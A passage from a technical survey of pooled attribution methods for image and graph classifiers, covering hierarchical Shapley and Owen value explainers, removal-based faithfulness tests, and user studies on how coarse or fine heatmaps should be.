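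Each split needs two runs of the network and leads to four smaller calculations, two for each half. A complete tree of depth $d$ therefore takes $\tfrac23(4^d-1)$ runs, which is 170 for four levels and about 700,000 for ten. Reaching single pixels in a 224-by-224 image takes 16 levels, or almost 3 billion runs. In practice one sets a budget, keeps splitting the region with the highest total score until the budget runs out, and then spreads the score evenly inside each remaining region. The tree's borders then matter a lot, because if they match the object poorly, more cuts are needed and each one uses part of the budget.

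PartitionSHAP, the image explainer in the widely used SHAP software, splits an image at the midpoint of its longer side, then splits each half the same way, regardless of what the image shows. A comb that lies across the first cut ends up in two separate branches, so the method has to explore both.

ShapBPT builds its tree from the pixels upwards, repeatedly merging the two neighbouring regions with the smallest distance. This distance is the squared colour range of the merged region, times its area, times the square root of its perimeter. If joining a piece of comb to the sky gives ten times the colour range of joining two pieces of comb, the distance is a hundred times larger for merged regions of the same area and perimeter, so the pieces of comb merge first. The area term keeps the tree balanced. Building the tree requires no runs of the network. For the scoring, Rashid and colleagues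 tested budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 runs.

On 100 photographs with a budget of 100 runs, removing colour from the distance lowered the best overlap with the object by 24%, and removing the perimeter lowered it by 4%. The team reports that ShapBPT generally did better than PartitionSHAP with the same budget across seven image tasks, and that it already beat most other methods with 100 runs. For a ResNet50 classifier, PartitionSHAP had a slightly better insertion score than ShapBPT but a worse deletion score.

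One of the seven tasks used an artificial model whose output is the visible fraction of the object. This model has no interactions, so every tree would give the same Owen values if they were computed in full. ShapBPT's advantage on this task comes entirely from reaching the object's outline in fewer cuts. On a real network, the choice of tree changes the values, and a good overlap with the object doesn't show that those values are better.

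*Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* uses the network to build the tree. The smallest regions are the areas enclosed by edges that an edge detector finds. O-Shap runs the network on each region with the rest of the image masked, then merges neighbours that produce similar outputs. This usually gives four or five levels. The paper proves that if the network assigns a part to a class, it also assigns the larger region containing that part to the same class, but the proof assumes that a merged region's score is the average of its parts' scores. This can fail when features interact. If $f=x_1+x_2-3x_1x_2$, each feature alone gives 1, but both together give −1 rather than the average, 1.

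The amount of computation O-Shap needs depends on the number of branches at each level. Arranging 50 features in three levels of 2, 5 and 5 branches reduces the number of subsets from $2^{50}$ to $2^{12}$, or 4,096. The paper reports running time rather than the number of network runs. O-Shap took 2.52 seconds per image on ResNet50, compared with 3.65 for ordinary SHAP. Moving from the small ResNet18 to the large ResNet101 added only 0.2 seconds, so most of the time is probably spent on work other than running the network.

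On photographs with object masks, O-Shap's average overlap with the object was 0.338, compared with 0.278 for the next best method, SHAP. SHAP agreed better with bounding boxes, scoring 0.615 to O-Shap's 0.471. The numerical comparison includes neither PartitionSHAP nor a tree of superpixels, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the tree.

### Shapes as players

*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) keeps nested regions but gives up Owen values. It takes its regions from the Tree of Shapes, an older image analysis tool. A shape is a connected patch that is darker or brighter than some threshold, with its holes filled in. Using every brightness level as a threshold produces many shapes, any two of which are either nested or separate. MorphoSHAP drops shapes that overlap too much with ones it has already kept, and labels the rest by size and form, such as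 "circle" or "elongated".

Each shape is then a player in an ordinary Shapley calculation. A pixel inside a shape stays visible if at least one shape containing it is present, and turns grey otherwise. Pixels outside all shapes always stay visible, so the scores cover only the part of the output that depends on the shapes. KernelSHAP estimates the Shapley values by running the network on a sample of subsets of the shapes and fitting a weighted linear model. The budget is 1,024 subsets per image, though in a test on 200 images the average results stopped improving at 256.

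Prabhakaran and colleagues compared the methods on three networks and five data sets. The table gives the average areas under the deletion and insertion curves for photographs (ImageNet), satellite images (EuroSAT) and galaxies (Galaxy10). Lower deletion and higher insertion scores are better.

| Method | ImageNet, deletion | ImageNet, insertion | EuroSAT, deletion | EuroSAT, insertion | Galaxy10, deletion | Galaxy10, insertion |
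|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.144 | 0.435 | 0.197 | 0.277 | 0.147 | 0.572 |
| KernelSHAP on SLIC superpixels | 0.223 | 0.736 | 0.364 | 0.616 | 0.138 | 0.776 |
| Owen values, rectangular tree | 0.280 | 0.847 | 0.384 | 0.683 | 0.083 | 0.843 |
| Owen values, ShapBPT's tree | 0.175 | 0.792 | 0.330 | 0.633 | 0.074 | 0.811 |
| MorphoSHAP | 0.126 | 0.876 | 0.116 | 0.885 | 0.116 | 0.876 |

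On all three data sets, ShapBPT's tree did better than the rectangular tree on deletion and worse on insertion. This matches the ShapBPT paper's ResNet50 result and suggests that following colours is a trade-off.

MorphoSHAP leads in five of the six columns, but the comparison favours it. The team tested each method in its own units, so MorphoSHAP's curves advance one shape at a time, and a single shape can cover more than half of the image. The first step can therefore restore or delete the object along with much of its surroundings. A fair comparison would plot the output against the number of visible pixels.

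The method takes 0.13 seconds per ImageNet photograph, compared with 0.29 for ShapBPT. This is probably because many photographs yield few shapes, and ten shapes, for example, have only 1,024 subsets. Keeping more of the overlapping shapes improved both scores but more than doubled the time.

Labeled shapes also allow pooling over many images, because a small circle means the same thing in each. For round, smooth galaxies, the highest-scoring shape was a circle in 64% of cases. But these summaries need checking, because the paper's text gives rectangles as the main evidence for street signs, at 46%, while its table lists rectangles at 10%.

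MorphoSHAP's heatmaps are unsuitable for further pooling. Each pixel receives the full score of every shape that contains it, so a shape with a score of 0.4 and 1,000 pixels would add 400 to the heatmap's total. Combining its results requires adding up the shapes' scores instead.

### Events and their features

A graph that changes over time is a list of events, such as a user editing a Wikipedia page at a certain moment. Each event has its own features, so events and features form a natural two-level tree. Sussek and Heindorf (2026), in *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values*, first compute a Shapley value for each event, replacing absent events with an average one. They then want to know which features of an event mattered. Making every feature of every event a player would take a lot of computation, and the features' Shapley values would not in general add up to the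 event's value, for the same reason that 2/3 differed from 1/2. They therefore use Owen values, with each event as a group of features.

To reduce computation, the method uses another definition of the Owen value, as a Shapley value inside a Shapley value. The inner Shapley value divides an event's score among its features. The method samples $k$ subsets of the other events and $l$ subsets of this event's features and runs the network on every combination, so the number of runs is about $kl$. On the Wikipedia data, explaining a prediction by events took about 1.8 seconds. Dividing a single event's score among its features took about 50 seconds, so the paper does this only for the three events with the highest scores.

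The feature-level and event-level explanations had average ranks of 1.58 and 2.19 over all data sets and measures, ahead of two earlier methods, TempME (2.92) and TGNN-Explainer (3.31). Part of the gap comes from how the comparison was set up. TGNN-Explainer considers only 20 randomly chosen events and leaves all others in the graph, and the team had to reconstruct part of TempME's code.

A better demonstration is the fault that scoring at two levels exposed. Sussek and Heindorf trained a network to predict the current time from a graph, using only the gaps between events as input, and every gap was 1. The task should have been impossible, but the network did well. The event-level scores pointed to one uninformative-looking event, and the feature-level scores traced most of its contribution to the node at its far end, which had no earlier neighbours. For such nodes, the network's code filled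 in dummy events dated to time zero, and the gap back to zero gave the network the absolute time.

### Searching for the group

All the methods above need groups or a tree in advance. For graphs, SubgraphX (2021) searches for the group instead. Sussek and Heindorf describe it as combining Shapley values with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries sequences of choices and puts more effort into the promising ones. Computing Shapley values requires running the network on altered graphs, whereas the subgraph relevance from walks comes from a backward pass through the network on the original graph.

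For images, several recent methods search for a small set of regions that is enough to produce the prediction. The basic version is greedy, like the search for relevant subgraphs, and at each step adds the region that raises the output most. Ranking 64 regions this way takes 2,080 model runs, and the search can again miss regions that matter only in combination.

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, offer two remedies. CoPAIR merges the regions into coarser groups, tests each group and the best pairs of groups, and starts the greedy search from the winner. Its second method, TRACE, searches for a set of a fixed size:

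1. Draw many random sets of $k$ regions, at first with equal chances for every region.
2. Run the network on each set, with the other regions masked.
3. Keep the sets with the highest output, and raise the chances of the regions that appear in them often.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds and return the best set found.

The number of runs is the number of rounds times the number of sets per round, and doesn't depend on how many regions the image has. The search may miss the best set, since there are 4.4 billion ways to choose just 8 regions out of 64.

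Gu and colleagues tested TRACE on language models that answer questions about pictures and sometimes describe an object that isn't there. They searched for the regions behind the false answer and applied the resulting mask as a single intervention. This corrected 94% of cases for one model and 96% for another. The test is more direct evidence than overlap with object outlines because it changes the model's answer. However, the masked picture could still cause a new error that happens to produce the right answer.

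Unlike a pooled score, a sufficient set gives no shares, and its regions have no separate scores to add up. The two also differ when evidence is duplicated. If either of two eyes is enough to recognise a face, the smallest sufficient set contains one eye, and which one may depend on the random draws. A reader could conclude that the other eye doesn't matter, whereas Shapley values would give both eyes the same score. Gu and colleagues also describe a version of the search that rewards a set if removing it lowers the output. With enough weight on that criterion, the search would have to include both eyes.

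## Testing whether a pooled explanation is faithful

Pooled scores can add up to the output exactly and still misrepresent the network, so researchers test them by altering the input. If the comb has the highest score in an image of a rooster, hiding it should lower the output for "rooster" more than hiding another region of the same size. The result depends on how much the researchers hide at each step and what they replace it with. Either choice can favour fine explanations over coarse ones, or the reverse.

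### Running a removal test

A removal test has five steps:

1. Choose a unit of removal, such as a pixel, a square, a superpixel or a node.
2. Choose a replacement for the removed units, such as black, the average colour or a blurred copy of the image.
3. Rank the units by relevance score and replace them one after another, starting at the top.
4. Record the output for the explained class after each replacement, and average it over the whole run.
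5. Repeat the run with controls, at least with the same units in random order.

*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* extended Bach and colleagues' pixel-by-pixel test from digits to photographs. It replaced small square regions with random values, a method called region perturbation.

Some researchers record accuracy in step 4 instead of the output. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, advise against this because accuracy also depends on the other classes. If a pixel supports "rooster" and "hen" equally, removing it lowers both outputs but doesn't change the predicted class.

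The random control provides a baseline for judging other scores. Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, explained VMamba, an image classifier that scans a picture in four directions. On 1,000 photographs, they replaced pixels with the average colour, once starting from the most relevant and once from the least relevant, and took the difference between the areas under the two resulting curves. For the smaller of two VMamba models, a random order scored 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero. Gradient times input scored 0.12, but its score was above zero on only 51% of the images. Their own method scored 4.16.

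### Using the same unit for every explanation

A region map gives every pixel in a region the same score, so the software running a pixel-by-pixel test has to order those pixels arbitrarily. A test that removes patches needs one score per patch, so one has to pool a pixel map before testing it, and the test result no longer describes the original map.

In one linear model, four pixels contribute 5, 3, 4 and −2 to an output of 10. A pixel map gives these four values, and a region map pools the first two into 8 and the last two into 2. Both maps are exactly right. Removing single pixels in the order of the pixel map takes the output to 5, 1, −2 and 0, an average of 1. The region map determines only that the first pair goes before the last pair. Averaged over the possible orders within each pair, the output goes to 6, 2, 1 and 0, an average of 2.25. A lower average is better, so the pixel map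 scores better. The maps tie if whole pairs are removed, because the output then goes to 2 and 0 under both.

The pixel-by-pixel test is still useful for measuring how much detail pooling has discarded. To find out which of two methods gives better scores, however, one should pool both to the same units and remove those units. When the units are superpixels, it also helps to test a grid of squares and a random grouping of pixels, each with as many groups as there are superpixels. If the superpixels do no better than the squares, there is little reason to think that their borders help.

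The size and position of the units can also affect the result. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, trained a network to produce pixel maps that do well on deletion and insertion. Ranking single pixels during training might have taught the network to exploit peculiarities of the classifier, and a fixed grid might have favoured patterns that happened to line up with it. The researchers therefore averaged each map within the cells of a grid whose cell size and position changed at random. The grid had 7 to 28 cells per side, so the cells in an image 224 pixels wide were between 32 and 8 pixels wide.

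Their evaluation varies the replacement, and a test of pooled scores would similarly benefit from varying the grid. If a method does better than others with 32-pixel squares but worse with 8-pixel squares, the result depends on the grid as well as on the scores.

### Comparing nodes with walks

Schnake and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison of explanations at different granularities, in a test they call node flipping. The test compares GNN-LRP's walk scores with node scores, which are the same walk scores pooled by starting node. Both explanations are tested by removing nodes, so they differ only in how finely they divide the relevance.

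In the activation and pruning tasks, the estimated relevance of each possible subgraph determines which node to add or remove next. This estimate is the sum of the node scores in the subgraph, or the subgraph relevance if the explanation uses walks. Activation starts from an empty graph and repeatedly adds the node that raises the estimate most, so a good explanation makes the output rise quickly. Pruning starts from the complete graph and repeatedly removes the node that changes the estimate least, so a good explanation keeps the output steady for as long as possible.

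The path A–B–C from the earlier example shows how the two orders can differ. Its node scores are 0.6, −0.1 and 0.3, so the node-based order is A, C, B. The walk-based order also starts with A, which has a subgraph relevance of 0.2. Adding B next raises the relevance to 1.0, while adding C raises it only to 0.3, so the order is A, B, C. If the model's output for each subgraph equalled its subgraph relevance, the outputs would be 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8 in the node-based order, and 0.2, 1.0 and 0.8 in the walk-based order.

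The table gives the average output during activation, where higher is better, and the average change in output during pruning, where lower is better. The table also includes GNNExplainer for comparison. The energy figures are in thousands.

| Task and network | Activation, nodes | Activation, walks | Activation, GNNExplainer | Activation, random | Pruning, nodes | Pruning, walks | Pruning, GNNExplainer | Pruning, random |
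|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial graphs, GCN | 2.29 | 2.72 | 2.65 | 0.75 | 2.55 | 1.93 | 2.10 | 3.39 |
| Artificial graphs, GIN | 3.60 | 3.92 | 3.81 | 1.39 | 3.20 | 2.85 | 3.05 | 4.89 |
| Artificial graphs, spectral | 1.39 | 2.29 | 1.30 | 0.04 | 2.78 | 2.22 | 2.61 | 3.77 |
| Sentiment, GCN | 19.58 | 20.05 | 20.23 | 15.27 | 21.16 | 20.12 | 20.37 | 22.89 |
| Molecular energy, SchNet | 10.39 | 10.47 | 10.41 | 8.00 | 5.44 | 5.39 | 5.43 | 7.97 |
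| Dipole moment, SchNet | 0.87 | 1.09 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Photographs, VGG-16 | 13.18 | 14.04 | – | 7.90 | 6.67 | 6.05 | – | 11.47 |

Walks did better than nodes in all 14 comparisons, so pooling by node loses information that helps to predict the network's behaviour. The gap is very small for molecular energy and much larger for the dipole moment, which Schnake and colleagues suggest depends on interactions over longer distances. They call GNN-LRP systematically the best method in the benchmark, but GNNExplainer did slightly better on activation in the sentiment task. The tables give no margins of error, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

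On VGG-16, treated as a graph of 14 by 14 positions, the attribution method mattered more than granularity. Node scores from gradient times input reached 9.46 on activation. Switching to LRP scores raised this by 3.72, and going from nodes to walks raised it by another 0.86. Finer units don't always help when the scores are noisy. With gradient times input on the artificial graphs, the GCN's activation result fell from 2.00 for nodes to 1.86 for walks.

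The test may underestimate the advantage of walks because greedy search can miss nodes that matter only together. At regular intervals, the team therefore chose a node by its own score instead.

### Stability and fidelity with superpixels

Pooling also makes explanations more stable. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks*, compared heatmaps from networks with the same architecture but different training. For small images, they trained the networks on separate parts of the data. For ImageNet, they downloaded two versions of the same network from different software packages. The pixel maps for the same image often looked quite different, but averaging the scores within superpixels made them considerably more alike.

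This result needs care, because averaging over fixed groups can never push two maps further apart in squared distance. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two networks' scores for pixel $i$, and $\bar d_S$ is the mean difference in group $S$, then

$$\sum_i d_i^2-\sum_S |S|\,\bar d_S^{\,2}=\sum_S |S|\,\mathrm{Var}(d_S)\ge 0.$$

Suppose two relevance maps differ by 0.3 at one pixel and −0.1 at another. The squared differences add up to 0.10. Averaging each map over the two pixels leaves a difference of 0.1 at both, so the total falls to 0.02. Averaging never increases this total, even when the groups are meaningless, and a single group covering the whole image would bring the maps closest together. The superpixels are also computed from the photograph, not the network, so both pooled maps share the same borders, which probably raises their measured similarity further.

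Stability therefore has to be weighed against fidelity, which Gong and colleagues measured on 200 ImageNet photographs. They compared single pixels with superpixels, squares and random groups, keeping the number of groups the same. The table gives their results in percent for two of the four attribution methods. "Correlation" is the correlation between the average score of randomly chosen regions and the drop in output when those regions are hidden.

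| Units | Gradient, deletion | Gradient, insertion | Gradient, correlation | Integrated gradients, deletion | Integrated gradients, insertion | Integrated gradients, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 14.0 | 54.2 | 27.9 | 11.3 | 60.5 | 30.8 |
| Superpixels | 13.8 | 62.9 | 27.2 | 13.4 | 64.4 | 31.7 |
| Squares | 21.4 | 58.0 | 26.8 | 18.5 | 61.8 | 30.4 |
| Random groups | 23.0 | 42.9 | 24.1 | 21.2 | 49.3 | 4.6 |

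Superpixels did better than squares and random groups on every measure for all four methods, so averaging alone can't explain their advantage. The comparison with pixels is less clear. For integrated gradients, superpixels improved insertion but made deletion worse, so a paper that reported only one of these tests could conclude either that superpixels help or that they hurt.

Small superpixels made explanations much more stable with little or no loss of fidelity, while very large ones reduced both stability and fidelity. Gong and colleagues found that dividing an image into 1,000 to 2,000 groups worked well. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, that is 25 to 50 pixels per group, a much finer division than the 49 squares in the rooster example.

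### Keeping enough of the image to preserve the prediction

Another test asks how much of an image the network needs to give the same answer. Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, let the user state a confidence level, such as 95%, and then look for a part of each image that should preserve the predicted class that often. The method is an application of conformal prediction, which uses past cases to set error rates:

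1. For each image in a calibration set, find the highest score threshold at which the pixels above it are enough to preserve the class.
2. Choose a common threshold that is no higher than the individual thresholds of about 95% of these images.
3. In each new image, keep everything that scores above the common threshold and replace the rest with a fixed baseline value.

In the superpixel version, a region stays if enough of its pixels score above the threshold, so the pooling counts pixels instead of adding their scores. Alkhatib and Lowry tested both versions with a ResNet50 classifier on six image datasets. The averages below are for FastSHAP, a trained network that estimates Shapley values quickly, at a stated confidence of 95%.

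| What the method keeps | Average distance from 95% | Average share of the image |
|---|---|---|
| Superpixels with enough high-scoring pixels | 2.0 points | 52% |
| Pixels above a threshold | 6.1 points | 60% |
| Top-ranked pixels up to a fixed total score | 1.7 points | 77% |

Superpixels matched the stated confidence more closely than pixels above a threshold did. On Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, superpixels preserved the class in 96.0% of cases and the pixels in 84.8%. This is likely because the method works as intended only if keeping more of the image never changes the class back, a condition that images made of scattered pixels probably violate more often than images made of whole regions.

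The last row shows that pixels can track the confidence level just as well, but only by keeping three quarters of the image. Even a useless ranking could meet the target if nearly everything were kept. With KernelSHAP scores and superpixels, for example, the method kept at least 94% of the image on average in every data set. A preserved prediction is therefore informative only if we also know how large the kept part is.

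### When removal creates an unfamiliar image

The most serious objection to removal tests is that the altered images look unlike anything in the training data. This difference alone may lower the network's output, even if the removed pixels were unimportant. This probably happened when Telnoff and colleagues blacked out the background of scanned documents.

Wang and Wang demonstrated the problem on VGG-16. At the start of the test, hiding random pixels lowered the output faster than hiding the pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest. Methods that mark scattered pixels, such as guided backpropagation, also did better than methods that mark connected areas. Hiding scattered pixels apparently damages an image more than hiding one connected area of the same total size.

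To separate the effect of scattering from that of relevance, they took the 15,000 to 30,000 pixels with the highest Grad-CAM scores and hid them in random order. This lowered the output faster than either the normal Grad-CAM order or a random order over the whole image. The advantage over Grad-CAM was greatest when about half of the chosen pixels were hidden. It disappeared once all of them were hidden, because both orders had then hidden the same pixels.

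A deletion test that removes individual pixels is therefore biased against explanations pooled over regions. This may also explain why superpixels made integrated gradients do worse on deletion and better on insertion. Removing a connected region leaves the rest of the photograph intact, and restoring one gives the network a recognisable piece of the object.

### Changing the replacement

No replacement for a removed region is neutral. Black is a strong signal in a bright picture, the average colour leaves visible edges, and blurring preserves some of the information it should remove. But blurring avoids sharp artificial borders, so researchers often use it as a second check.

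Kakati and Puhan show how much the result can depend on the replacement used. They compared their method with MambaLRP, an earlier version of LRP for this kind of network, on two sizes of VMamba. They chose replacement with the average colour as the main test in advance, and they chose all settings on 1,000 separate images. In the main test, their method did better by 0.28 on the smaller model and by 0.09 on the larger one. With blurred replacement, the 95% interval for the difference was 0.00 to 0.12 on the smaller model and −0.03 to 0.09 on the larger one. By the criteria they had set beforehand, this meant their method was no worse than MambaLRP on the smaller model and equivalent to it on the larger one.

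The baseline used to compute the scores is a separate choice and had an even larger effect. With the same replacement in the test, integrated gradients scored 0.42 on the smaller model with an average-colour baseline and 2.54 with the mean of four random-noise baselines. A difference in scores between two attribution methods can therefore come from their baselines.

Schinagl and colleagues average their results over black, average-colour and blurred replacements. The average depends less on any one replacement, but it can hide disagreement between them, so the separate results are worth reporting too. Another remedy is to retrain the network on images with the top-ranked pixels removed, so that the test images resemble its training data. This requires a new network for each number of removed pixels, and the test then evaluates those new networks instead of the one that needed explaining.

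Repeating a test doesn't give independent evidence of faithfulness if the explanation was optimised for that test. The method of Schinagl and colleagues can adjust to each test image in a few steps by optimising approximations of deletion and insertion. With three steps, deletion on one vision transformer improved from 0.138 to 0.122 and insertion from 0.611 to 0.649. These gains show that the optimisation works, but other measures are needed to tell whether the maps describe the network better. The team also reports some of these measures.

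### Networks with known answers

If we knew which inputs a network uses, we could check an explanation without removing any inputs. CLEVR-XAI approximates this knowledge with masks of the relevant objects, but a trained network may use something else. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on artificial images with relevant objects in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy while ignoring the objects in the centre. An explanation that correctly left those objects out would have scored lower against masks of all the relevant objects.

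The team therefore built a 17-layer network and set its weights by hand. The network counts the pixels of each chosen colour and predicts which colour is most common. To recognise a colour, it checks the red, green and blue values separately, giving 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. It then adds the three results, subtracts 2 and replaces negative values with zero, so only a pixel that matches in all three gives 1. By design, every pixel of a chosen colour matters equally.

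Zhang and colleagues used this network to evaluate the removal tests. Unfamiliar colours don't affect the output of one version of the network, but they change the output of another unpredictably, as they might in a trained network. They ranked attribution methods by each removal test and measured the correlation between each ranking and the correct one, where 1 means perfect agreement.

| Test | Network ignores unfamiliar colours | Network reacts unpredictably |
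|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

With the unpredictable network, insertion was no better than guessing. Sensitivity-N performed best. It removes random sets of features and checks whether the output changes in line with the sum of their scores, so it is well suited to testing pooling by addition.

The same set-up shows how much the choice of regions matters. To pass, an explanation had to score at least 0.5 for agreement with the true pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1. LIME failed with Felzenszwalb's regions but passed with Quickshift's. When the team raised the threshold to 0.6, only the regions from SAM passed. The baseline also mattered for integrated gradients, which failed with a black baseline but passed with the true background, a dark grey that is hard to tell from black.

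A hand-built network behaves differently from a trained one in many ways, so passing this test doesn't establish that a method works on VGG-16. Failure is more informative, because there is little reason to trust a method on harder cases if it can't explain a network that counts colours.

### Removing parts of the network

Pooled scores for parts of a network also need testing, because conservation doesn't show that they are faithful. VMamba carries information from one position in the image to later ones through an internal memory. Kakati and Puhan's method assigned this memory 30% of the difference in output between the original images and noise images. If this score predicted the effect of removal, the output should have fallen when they stopped the smaller model from carrying the differences forward. Instead, it rose by 29% of the output difference.

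The scores for other parts only weakly predicted the effect of removing those parts, even though the scores satisfied conservation to machine precision. The correlation between relevance and the drop in output was 0.24 for the whole scanning branch of a block and −0.11 for memory within a block.

The parts of the network multiply one another, so the effect of removing one depends on the others. For very small changes to the input, with the simplest propagation rule, relevance and measured effect differed by at most 0.14%. The two disagreed when the researchers removed a whole mechanism, which is the kind of change readers tend to have in mind when they see a large pooled score.

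### Warning signs

A reported test of a pooled explanation deserves suspicion if:

- the competing explanations use different units, or each step removes a larger area for one than for another;
- there is no random order for comparison, or the result is barely better than random;
- the paper reports deletion without insertion, or uses only one replacement and one region size;
- the region map is more stable, but nobody compared it with squares or random groups;
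- the prediction survives, but the paper doesn't give the share of the image that remained;
- the researchers tuned the regions, the operator or a setting such as the discount α on the test they report;
- the main evidence is that the highlighted regions match objects that people recognise.

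## Choosing a level of detail for the reader

Removal tests show whether an explanation matches the network, but not whether a person can use it. To find out, researchers show people several explanations and either ask which they prefer or measure how well they perform a task. The two methods often give conflicting results, and hardly any studies have varied only the level of detail.

### Preference and performance

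Prabhakaran and colleagues measured both recognition and preference for MorphoSHAP, which scores an image by its connected light and dark shapes. They showed 43 participants 20 photographs each. Participants first saw only the region that one of four methods ranked highest, and chose the object's name from four options or answered "not sure". Every region had the same area as MorphoSHAP's top shape, so no method gained by showing more of the picture. They then saw the whole photograph with its correct label and heatmaps from all four methods, and picked the clearest and most accurate one.

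Participants guessed correctly in 91.7% of cases with Grad-CAM, 89.7% with MorphoSHAP, 85.6% with ShapBPT and 81.6% with PartitionSHAP. Grad-CAM and MorphoSHAP are effectively tied, because with about 244 trials per method, the two-point gap between them comes to about five answers. The paper reports a significant effect of the method on accuracy, but this probably reflects the larger gap to PartitionSHAP. Participants chose MorphoSHAP as the best explanation in 60.1% of trials and Grad-CAM in only 15.2%, even though MorphoSHAP didn't help them guess more accurately. Decision times did not differ significantly.

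Both questions can also favour a less faithful explanation. A person who has just read the label "dog" will probably prefer the heatmap that outlines the dog, whether or not the network used all of it. The guessing task measures whether people recognise the visible piece, so if a network identified dogs by their leads, a faithful explanation would show the lead and participants would guess less accurately.

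The user study of DSEG-LIME measured only preference. Knab and colleagues asked 59 people online and 28 people near their research group to rank five LIME explanations for each of 20 images. The explanations had similar numbers of regions, but one used SAM's object outlines and the other four each used a different superpixel algorithm. On a scale where 5 is best, the explanations with SAM's outlines had an average rank of 4.16 and took 60% of the first places. Felzenszwalb's algorithm came second with 3.25, and Quickshift averaged 1.99. The study shows that people like regions shaped like objects, but it doesn't show whether they prefer coarse or fine explanations, because participants did not see DSEG-LIME's finer second round.

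Performance is a better guide to usefulness. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps and considered only how well people did their tasks. Heatmaps sometimes helped, more often made no difference, and sometimes made performance worse. They rarely helped people classify images, but were more useful for predicting a model's behavior or checking the model, especially when the task depended on knowing where the model was looking.

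An appealing heatmap can make people less critical. In one reviewed study, well-placed heatmaps led participants to agree with the model whether it was right or wrong. In a 2019 study, Biessmann and Refiano had people classify segments of images and found that performance depended on the attribution method. According to Müller, they also suggested that explanations that are easy to use can lead people to copy the model's errors.

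### Learning to predict a network

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues measured usefulness by how well people learned to predict a network's answers. They recruited 1,150 people online, of whom 723 passed the checks for attention and understanding. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's predictions and, in most groups, a heatmap for each image. They then predicted the network's answers for seven new images without heatmaps.

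The researchers used three tasks:

- In the first, a network distinguished huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass.
- In the second, a network distinguished two plant families by their leaves. The families have leaves of similar shape, and the network seemed to use the veins or the edges.
- In the third, a network often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

The images for both animal tasks were chosen so that the network got half of them wrong, so recognising the animal did not help in predicting the network's answer.

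The table gives each group's accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who saw no heatmaps, averaged over the rounds. An asterisk marks a significant improvement. Grad-CAM and occlusion produce coarse maps, and the other four methods score single pixels. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many slightly noisy copies of the image.

| Method | Detail | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
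| Grad-CAM | Coarse | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | Coarse | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | Fine | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | Fine | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | Fine | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | Fine | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

In the husky task, Grad-CAM raised average accuracy from about 62% to 82%. Deletion test results did not predict which methods would help. The compressed file size of the heatmaps, which Samek and colleagues used as a proxy for readability, was a better predictor in this task, where the simplest maps were the most useful. In the leaf task, file size showed no clear relation to usefulness.

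### Does the right level depend on the size of the feature?

The plain gradient was one of the two least useful methods for huskies and wolves, but tied for the most useful for leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that the best level of detail depends on the size of the feature the network uses. The gradient tends to break a large area into scattered spots, so a participant can't tell whether the network used the whole background or a combination of small details. Coarse maps show the background clearly but can't single out a vein or the edge of a leaf. The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results and did not test it separately.

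Their figures support only half of this claim. For huskies and wolves, the two coarse methods average 1.28 and the four fine ones 1.12. For leaves, both groups average about 1.10, so coarse maps did about as well as fine ones even when the feature was small. Colin and colleagues also suggest that people needed more time to learn from coarse maps of leaves. After the first round, participants with occlusion maps were behind those with gradient maps, at 78.8% compared with 83.2%, but those with Grad-CAM had already reached 81.9%. The asterisks don't settle the question either, because they mark comparisons with no heatmap, not comparisons between methods.

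The noise in a map may matter more than its level of detail. SmoothGrad scores single pixels just as the plain gradient does, but its maps are less noisy, and it helped in both tasks. The gradient's poor result on the background could therefore come from its noise rather than its fine resolution.

None of these studies varied granularity alone. Colin and colleagues changed the attribution method, Knab and colleagues kept the method but changed the borders, and Prabhakaran and colleagues changed both. The closest to a clean comparison is a study of radiologists by Famiglini and colleagues, which Müller describes. The radiologists diagnosed bone fractures more accurately with detailed maps than with coarse ones, but only the more experienced radiologists benefited. The right level of detail may therefore depend on the reader as well as the feature.

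Müller also reports an earlier experiment in which people had to recognise what an image showed from small segments of it. When a single object defined the class, segments from XRAI, which selects whole regions, were easier to recognise than segments from Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's segments were easier to recognise for complex scenes. This suggests that no single way of dividing an image suits every kind of content, though here too the comparison varied the method as well as the regions.

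A direct test would pool one set of relevance scores into pixels, small squares and large squares, and use all three versions in both the husky task and the leaf task. If the hypothesis is right, large squares should work best for the background and small units for the leaves. If the same size works best in both tasks, the hypothesis is wrong. Colin and colleagues estimate that evaluating one method in one task costs about $50, so these six conditions would cost about $300.

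Changing the level of detail would probably not have helped with the foxes, where no method was useful. A heatmap can show that the network used the ears, but not whether it responded to their shape, colour or size. Colin and colleagues found that heatmaps were generally less useful when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked alike. This did not always hold, since integrated gradients highlighted parts that were more alike for the leaves than for the foxes, yet it helped with the leaves. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) addresses the problem with methods that extract the visual patterns a network detects, so that an explanation can show what each pattern is as well as where it appears.

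### Showing several levels

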